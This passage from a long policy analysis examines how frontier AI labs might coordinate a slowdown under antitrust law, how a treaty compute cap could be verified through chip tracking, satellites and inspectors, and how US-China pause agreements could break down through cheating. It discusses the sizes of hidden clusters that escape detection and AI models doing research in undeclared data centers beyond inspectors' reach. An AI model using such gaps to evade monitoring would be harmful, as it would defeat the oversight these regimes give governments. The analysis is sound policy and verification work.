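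ICLE, a law and economics think tank, asked the antitrust agencies to restore a safe harbor for collaborations whose members together have no more than 20% of the market, and to add one for joint research with a 25% limit. Neither would help much with a slowdown, because a pact small enough to qualify would leave companies with at least three quarters of the market free to continue at full speed, and a pact that included all the leading companies would be too large to qualify.

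In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety conversations. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that governments would only have to allow these conversations, not take part in them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The companies would need the broad exemption to agree on a delay, since permission to talk would mostly protect activities that are already fairly safe under antitrust law.

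Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* as a class action in federal court in Northern California.

The complaint alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake. They want triple damages and a court order against the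 alleged pact.

They also argue that asking for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If judges accept that argument, cautious companies will have a reason not to ask whether their plans are legal.

No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. The plaintiffs can point to more than parallel behavior, because Lehane confirmed that the companies had been in contact. The cinema case also shows that a public invitation and matching responses can sometimes be enough to establish an agreement. But the companies may have discussed tests and security without discussing pace, and a company can call Amodei right without promising to do what he says. Their conduct since then does not look much like a pact, since Anthropic postponed its next training run and none of the other defendants has publicly done the same.

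The plaintiffs will also have to prove that they lost something. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the claimed harm as slower improvement in the chatbots that subscribers pay for. That harm is hard to value in money. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which a subscriber might never notice. An injunction could hurt the companies more than damages, because it might forbid the talks.

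The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360, meaning that the companies wanted to protect their position from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted whether companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits. The two requests are consistent, since a company that thinks development is too fast would ask for a law and for permission to coordinate until it passed. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would make the same requests, so officials have reason to look closely at the terms.

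Some critics on the left are just as suspicious. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, consider the request a ruse. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Miller, a lawyer at the firm Vinson & Elkins, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, as he writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Both views are convincing about safety work in general, but they offer less support to companies that want to promise one another to delay.

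*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing firms that agree safety requires slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. The most common answer was that these firms need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation that applies before a model is released, rather than a waiver or self-restraint, arguing that the major developers have already proved that their incentives do not keep people safe.

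The expert who gave the sharpest answer cited the engineers' case, saying that agencies would arguably break that precedent if they weighed safety against lost competition, and that other social goals would soon be competing for the same treatment. The expert still favored guidance, which is easier to change than a statute. Agencies could use guidelines to tell companies which safety talks are acceptable and when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but they could not make safety a defense in the subscribers' lawsuit, because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court. Guidance, the panel's preferred solution, is therefore good for shared tests but poor for a fixed wait. The Chamber did not say how many experts answered, so "most" may be a small number.

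Some members of Congress have been more willing to help. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Like Amodei's waiver, a narrow exemption would probably protect conversations better than it would protect a shared timetable.

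An American exemption would not apply in Europe, where all the big labs sell their products. Companies there could once ask the European Commission to approve an agreement in advance. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among Europe's washing-machine makers to stop making and importing the least efficient models. It accepted this limit on output partly because lower electricity use and pollution would benefit society. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished these individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only soft safe harbor it has since written for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

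Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement brings enough benefit to consumers, and they can be fined if they get it wrong. The Commission can still offer informal guidance. It can also declare on its own initiative that the ban does not apply to an agreement, though it never has. So the Commission could accommodate a safety pact if it wanted to, but nobody had asked it to when Constantin wrote. The washing-machine case even makes European law seem friendlier than American law to agreements with wide public benefits.

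### Whether the law or the rivalry matters more

Antitrust law can't explain why companies don't slow down unilaterally. Doing so has always been legal, and Anthropic did it in November without a waiver. The other companies haven't slowed down, either because they don't want to lose business or influence or because they don't think a delay is necessary.

The law matters much more to the next step, an agreement with limits and inspectors. In the two-firm example, a checkable promise was enough to stop the race even when both firms cared only about money. American law makes that promise legally risky to make and hard to enforce, because a company could not count on a court to uphold a contract that illegally restrains trade. An evaluator who tells one lab that another has broken its limit also creates evidence that the subscribers' lawyers could use. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab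 Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere risk of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration. A company that has already been sued will probably be even more careful.

However, the leading labs can lawfully show that they want a common limit by jointly asking Congress to impose one. They could publish a single draft bill with a waiting period and a compute limit, and the 1961 railroad case would protect them. On 30 November Amodei asked for a mandatory wait, while Altman and Brockman published a different plan based on capability thresholds. Google and SpaceXAI have not endorsed either. If fear of antitrust law were the main thing holding the companies back, their lobbying would look more united.

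Rivalry therefore seems to be a larger obstacle than antitrust law, though the law makes it harder to overcome. A waiver would probably lead to more talks and better tests fairly quickly. It would lead to a real slowdown only if the leading labs already wanted one and the outsiders were far enough behind. A waiver would not stop Chinese labs from staying outside any pact.

The head of a government project could order a pause without violating antitrust law, because the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government and a single company can't conspire with itself. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner imagines might not have the same protection if the labs kept competing outside it. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that American football teams could still be conspiring when they licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, because the teams remained separate businesses. But private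 labs would also be safe from antitrust claims if Congress ordered all of them to slow down, so antitrust law is a better argument for passing a statute than for taking over the labs.

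## How a compute cap would be checked in public and private hands

If Congress ordered every American lab to slow down, somebody would have to check that the labs obeyed. Under a treaty, each government would also have the harder job of convincing its rivals that nobody in its territory was cheating. To check a compute cap, inspectors would start by counting chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The treaty would carry out the kind of worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that Barnett and Scher proposed earlier that year. A milder slowdown could use a higher cap. But Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments need largely the same machinery even if they only want to slow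 or steer development.

### What the draft treaty would limit

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run in advance, and it may use only approved methods |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The ban starts well below the amount of computation leading developers now use for training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Biden's reporting rule started at a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation. People could keep using existing models.

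A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would then have to approve the run in writing, and inspectors from either country could refuse.

### From operations to chips

The cap limits operations, so inspectors need to know how many chips could break it and how quickly. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need about five years.

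The draft requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴, at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second | Time to reach 10²⁴, according to the draft | When officials should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
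| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume about 10¹⁵ operations a second. This figure assumes that the chips use less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and run at half their top speed for it. On either assumption, breaking the cap with 16 chips would be slow and impractical with today's methods.

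Officials would start with the largest clusters because they could break the cap soonest, are easiest to find, and hold most of the world's AI chips. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above the limit in its territory, listing each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Scher and colleagues still expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give the treaty's technical body two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into shared, monitored buildings, and their owners could use them remotely.

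New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the memory they need. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

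### Telling what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data center can see that the chips are running, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The draft proposes cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Training currently moves much more data between chips than ordinary use does, so inspectors could require connections that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train large ones.

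*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check that could back one another up: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments would need little preparation to start using the checks that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical checks until engineers have made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes most of the specific mechanisms as technologically immature.

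Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring inside chips could take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would station inspectors at data centers and require operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. That would be very expensive for an AI company that makes money by running models.

### Chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data center would have to be to escape inspectors. They rely on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI had located buildings that held just 15% of the chips, although it had looked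 only for large buildings.

Satellites can reliably find a data center with about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above about that size and missed all the smaller ones in its sample.

That leaves a wide gap between the 16 chips that owners must declare and the 10,000 that satellites can find. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 9,000 chips could reach the cap in just over three days. In 100 days it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government worked hard to conceal them. But they used public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

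A higher cap would be easier to check. Two proposals ban only training above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 10,000 chips about eight years. Inspection would therefore be easier for a government that wants a modest slowdown than for one that wants a halt. But a cap of 10²⁷ would permit runs ten times as large as the threshold above which Biden's rule asked developers to report.

### Why the draft also restricts research

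Any cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, 16 chips that would need five years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in about ten weeks three years from now. Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold improvement a year, which would cut the training time from five years to one month after a single year.

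The draft bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at scale, and having more chips would make it easier to find.

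Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including whistleblower channels, search warrants, auditors inside AI companies, and software that reads a company's code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors could also check the code for every large declared training run. A secret group with a better training method then couldn't use it on the monitored clusters without revealing it to the inspectors.

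Many researchers would stop just because the work had become illegal. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if many of them left their jobs.

These estimates are less reassuring when AI systems do the research, as OpenAI's agents increasingly do. Inspectors can interview human researchers or offer them asylum, but they can't do either with a copy of a model in an undeclared data center. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, particularly once research needs only chips.

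### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, identifies 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain. Governments could recover from some of them, such as a period when states refused to admit inspectors. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody is tracking, and five as almost impossible. Those five are better algorithms, new approaches that need much less computation, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

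A dangerous model is a lasting problem because it is easy to copy. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte of storage. A developer that deleted such a model could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, even on small clusters.

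Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. By that definition, the window may already have begun to close. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. But AI probably caused most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. If so, a cap that left today's models running would prevent larger training runs but let much of the research continue.

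Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so he recommends acting early. That advice would apply equally well in any year, so it is little help in estimating how much time is left. His specific suggestions are more useful. Governments could locate existing chips, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries and develop better monitoring, all at fairly low cost and without first agreeing to slow anything down.

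### What changes with the owner

The draft treaty lets private companies keep their chips and data centers. Many people outside a company's management know something about its data centers. Chip suppliers keep sales records, auditors examine the accounts, and customers may notice what the company is working on. Employees can resign and talk to a regulator.

Governments can also pay people to inform on companies. Scher suggests copying a Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government seems very unlikely to fine its own AGI project and give part of the fine to the employee who exposed it.

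Inspections could also expose private companies' secrets, because Chinese inspectors at an American lab would see code and data that Chinese competitors want. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they saw. Private chips are also spread across many more places than a single government project would use, and American owners might demand compensation if officials made them move their chips.

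A government that owned the data centers could register its chips almost immediately, without facing lawsuits. But it would have to let a rival's inspectors into sites it considered vital to national security. Scher and colleagues propose more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but concede that other countries might find this unfair. Barnett warns that states may refuse access to military data centers and classified research programs. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such objections, but note that legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers may matter before the technical limits do.

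Whistleblowing would probably work less well too. Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a secret government project can choose its staff for loyalty.

If the known labs were privately owned, a government could still start a secret one, but its preparations would be easier to notice. Officials would have to hire well-known researchers away from their jobs and get chips from companies that keep records. A government that had taken over the labs would already have both, and could switch from permitted to forbidden work in the same buildings.

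This advantage shrinks as private labs do more classified work. If a company's data center handles military secrets, the government may protect it from foreign inspectors as carefully as it would a military base.

### How treaties have treated private and state sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors regularly visit private factories. The organization that enforces it had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015) and planned 200 inspections for 2025. British companies must declare plants that work with certain chemicals, and most of these plants are eligible for inspection, according to guidance from the energy department, DESNZ. Governments submit to checks as well. They declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most were destroyed.

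The convention also lets a country demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. Scher points out that no country has ever used this right. America's implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection of this kind if he thinks it threatens national security. In 2017 the organization confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The next year, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Routine visits to declared factories could not have resolved this dispute.

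The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, including many that states own, but military use has often kept its inspectors out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept inspections. The United States voluntarily opens its civilian facilities, except those with direct national security significance. Other countries can negotiate an exemption for nuclear material in uses such as submarine reactors. The agency also depends on states' consent, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and AI chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

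The United States makes a similar distinction at home. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but it doesn't license the Navy's reactors.

Military secrecy doesn't always prevent inspection. Under the START I treaty, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors, who made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But those inspectors could check a limit largely by counting missiles. To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to find out what a rival's military computers were doing.

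Governments also tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, since the Soviet Union had hidden a large weapons program while a party to it. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*), but the United States rejected it in July 2001. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

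Biotechnology and drug companies were among the strongest opponents of inspections under the proposed biological weapons protocol, according to Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol*. But Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, reported that the US government was also worried about its own defenses against biological weapons. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision to reject the protocol a huge mistake. Both state and commercial secrets were obstacles to inspection, so the case gives little support to either state or private ownership.

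The type of weapon a treaty covered may have mattered more for verification than who owned the laboratories. A chemical weapons plant needs large amounts of particular chemicals, but a small sample of germs can grow in ordinary equipment. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told Congress that the biological convention was "inherently difficult to verify" and that national intelligence was essential for catching cheats (Lacey, 2001). Large training runs are more like chemical weapons in this respect, and research on algorithms is more like biological weapons.

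The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) suggested that governments would reassure others by routinely declaring the locations and general activities of their biological defense laboratories, whereas the same facts would cause suspicion if they leaked. Governments could similarly declare the location and size of their military data centers without revealing what they use them for, so that rivals would at least know which sites to watch.

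### Which checks depend on the owner

| Check | Private sites | State sites |
|---|---|---|
| Following new chips from the factory | Works | Works about as well, if the factories cooperate |
| Satellite images | Work for large sites | Work for large sites |
| Cameras, sensors and monitoring inside chips | Same technology, with trade secrets to protect | Same technology, but the military may refuse access |
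| Registration by the country's own officials | Slower, and owners may sue | Fast |
| Sales records and accounts | Usually available to investigators | The government can classify them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Easier to protect and reward | Staff risk prison |
| Fines and court orders | Available | Much weaker against the government itself |

The checks that depend least on who owns the data centers are good at finding large clusters. They could support a high cap on training whether companies or governments ran the data centers, provided that governments let inspectors in. They are much worse at finding a few hundred chips or a small group of researchers. To find those, inspectors need records and people willing to talk. Private ownership therefore becomes more useful to inspectors as the cap gets lower and as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to violate it.

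## Whether a rival power would agree to slow down

Inspectors have nothing to check until governments sign a treaty. Some people therefore think the rivalry between the United States and China matters far more to a slowdown than who owns the labs. If China doesn't slow down, the United States can do so only as far as its lead allows, whether the president orders a slowdown in a government project or Congress imposes one on private firms.

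### The argument that China would carry on

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did so, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

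He wanted to deny those countries chips and the machines that make chips. This would delay those countries by a few years, and the democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. The democracies' own companies would stay private, under a common legal framework.

Amodei's argument is strongest against a slowdown by the democracies alone. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after the United States gave up its own, and China might likewise speed up its AI development if the United States paused alone. The argument is weaker against a bargain in which each country stops only while the other does. Inspectors could already find very large computing clusters, and governments could pay for better monitoring if they wanted it.

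Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticizes people who think AI will inevitably seek power, because they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. His prediction about authoritarian governments is also an argument about incentives, but it leaves out their important incentive to keep control of their own AI. A government that lost that control could lose power at home, which the Chinese Communist Party has always tried hard to prevent.

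*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. Whether it would use advanced AI against other countries depends on how aggressive it is. If Americans have overestimated that danger, they could accept a smaller lead in AI. The distinction might not reassure Taiwan's government, however.

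By September, Amodei had partly changed his mind. In the last step of his plan for a slowdown, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

How long a country can risk stopping depends on how quickly its rival would catch up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) with two countries, one six months behind the other.

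The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them each month. When the leader stops, the follower progresses quickly at first, then more slowly as it runs out of things to copy. In the simplest version of the model, the time it needs to catch up is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where

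- G is the gap in capability when the leader stops,
- δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and
- a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Gan assumes that a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, twice the leader's original six-month lead. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. They are consistent only if the follower was getting about 80% of its progress from diffusion, a share that nobody has measured directly.

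On these assumptions, the leader could stop for up to a year even if the follower did not. It could also continue very slowly, because the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader would stay ahead even if it cut the share of its computing power used to develop better models from 50% to just under 1%, but it would eventually have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

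A one-sided slowdown at the wrong time could be worse than none. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country is 80% if both race. It is 29% if the leader pauses for the first 12 months but continues its safety research, and 97% if the leader limits the monthly risk from its own models. This limit slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up having done less safety research. The chance is 87% under a rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models, much like the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

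### What centralizing does to a lead

A government project might lengthen the American lead, but it might also frighten China into trying harder, and Hadshar and Davidson could not tell which effect would be larger.

The formula shows how they could cancel out. The changes in this table are invented, and the gap in capability is the same in every row.

| After the United States centralizes | Months to catch a stopped leader |
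|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 12 |
| Diffusion to China halves | 16 |
| China doubles the speed of its own research | 8 |
| Both | 10 |

In the last row, the American project has halved the leaks and has less time to spare than before. Officials who compared only the two countries' best models would not notice, because the gap between the models is the same. (In Gan's fuller version, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving diffusion gives about 15 months.)

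Chip controls slow China's own research and don't require a government project. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of that research by a quarter adds about a month and a half. But China may again respond, this time by building up its own chip industry.

### Why two governments might sign

Gan works out when an agreement would hold by giving both countries the same invented numbers. Survival is worth 1 point, and full control of what happens afterwards is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2.

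| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause and share control | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 each |
| Both race and share control | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 each |
| One races secretly and takes control | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 for the cheat |
| The other keeps its promise | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 for the victim |

Two rival countries deciding whether to slow down face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as labs that care only about money, so without monitoring both race. An agreement would raise each country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, and they can use part of that 1.5-point gain to detect cheating.

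Suppose a country is cheating and inspectors would discover it at an average rate of m times a month. Each country loses 27m points by monitoring at that rate. The other country has a response window of w months in which to discover the cheating and restart its own program before the cheater overtakes it. The chance of a discovery within that window is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, both countries race openly and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

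A cheat that escapes detection gets 2.2 points more than it would in an open race, while a country that keeps its promise gets 1.5 more. Cheating therefore stops being advantageous when mw reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window w of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 points.

At that level of monitoring, inspectors would catch only 32% of cheating attempts in time. That is just enough to make cheating no better than complying, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might reasonably want much better odds, which would require more monitoring.

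Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement, so m can't be higher than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The response window must then be at least 6.9 months. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country improves its models, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has the same gap to close as one that cheats at the beginning, but it has more chips, so it closes it in less time.

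| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the 1.5-point gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries would no longer agree to pay for the monitoring.

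Gan then changes one assumption at a time. In one version, both countries do the same safety research during the pause and inspectors verify it. His simulation of a three-year pause suggests this would cut the remaining risk by about a third. When he applies that cut to the 10% risk in the game, the agreement becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. A window of 5.4 months is then long enough, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

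If monitoring costs half as much as in the main example, a window of about three and a half months is enough, and the agreement holds until at least month 31.8. A country that started cheating after that could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't reach an agreement even at the start.

The AI Futures Project's plan includes a pause of five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods.

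### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The result also depends heavily on several of his assumptions.

Gan takes the growth of computing power as given. If it doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If a treaty stopped both countries from adding chips, the window in his model would not shrink. Governments would find such a treaty hard to accept, since they and their companies would still want chips to run existing models. Still, the result is a good reason to track new chips from the factory.

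He also assumes that the victim restarts as soon as it discovers cheating. If restarting takes a month, the agreement ends at month 14.8, and if it takes two months, the agreement ends at month 10.9.

The follower in Gan's model, on its own, does research only as fast as the leader would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries could never reach an agreement at the normal cost of monitoring. China is presumably somewhere between these cases. Chip controls help make an agreement possible because they keep the follower's own research slow.

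In the main example, each country expects half the control if they race openly. If the leader instead expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. A lead gives the United States more time to respond, but if it also makes China expect to do badly in the race, China has more reason to risk cheating.

In Gan's model, a government can benefit from cheating on a pause even if it gets ahead only temporarily. If the follower cheats from the start and nobody responds, it overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If governments cared only about who finished first, this follower would have nothing to gain by cheating.

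The leaders' fear of AI has a more complicated effect. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% after a three-year mutual pause and 80% in a race, so the stakes are far higher than in the game. If the leading power believed those numbers, it would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safer and the threat credible, but the agreement would last only until month 10.4. If the leaders put the risk of racing at only around 25%, the agreement would end almost immediately because a pause would gain them too little.

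Even the 2.3% figure depends on the danger ending everywhere as soon as the first country finishes. If each country's development stays dangerous until that country finishes, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%.

The window still shrinks under most of these changes. As long as computing power grows, governments that begin with annual checks will need more frequent ones later, even if neither country's models have improved.

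### What the model leaves out about ownership

Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker, so his results don't distinguish a government project from private labs. He also counts only the resources that inspections use and leaves out the risk of revealing military secrets to a rival.

Ownership could change several of his inputs. A government project might leak less and could restart as soon as the president ordered it. But if its data centers were on military sites, monitoring would be much more expensive, and in his example doubling that cost rules out an agreement. Investigators could check private labs more cheaply through their records and staff. Those labs could also restart quickly if the law that paused them allowed it as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach.

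### Whose promise a rival would believe

A president in charge of a government project could offer China a pause and order it the same day. If private labs were developing AGI, the president would first need a law allowing the government to stop their training. Until Congress passed that law, Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt an American promise to pause.

China can more easily control what its labs do while leaving them private. The government shut down most of the tutoring industry within months without owning it. American negotiators would have little reason to doubt that Beijing could stop its labs, but much more reason to doubt its claim to have done so.

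A government project would make an American offer to slow down easier to carry out but harder to trust. An essay in the Cairo Review warns that each country sees the other's growing control over its labs as evidence of militarization. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. The essay also says Beijing might take firmer control if it saw evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with different interests. Beijing might see an American government project as such evidence even before the project had achieved anything. If it responded by taking control of its own labs, both countries would have state projects to give up.

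Private labs have more freedom to propose cooperation. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially with China as a member. The Cairo Review argues that this would be useful because China will see American safety rules as an attempt to contain it if it has no part in making them.

A treaty seems most likely if the labs stay private and the government already has the legal power to stop their training. A president could then credibly promise to slow down without building something that looks like a weapons program. Labs in the United States are private, but no law gives the government this power.

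### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project owned by several governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would ban frontier training everywhere else.

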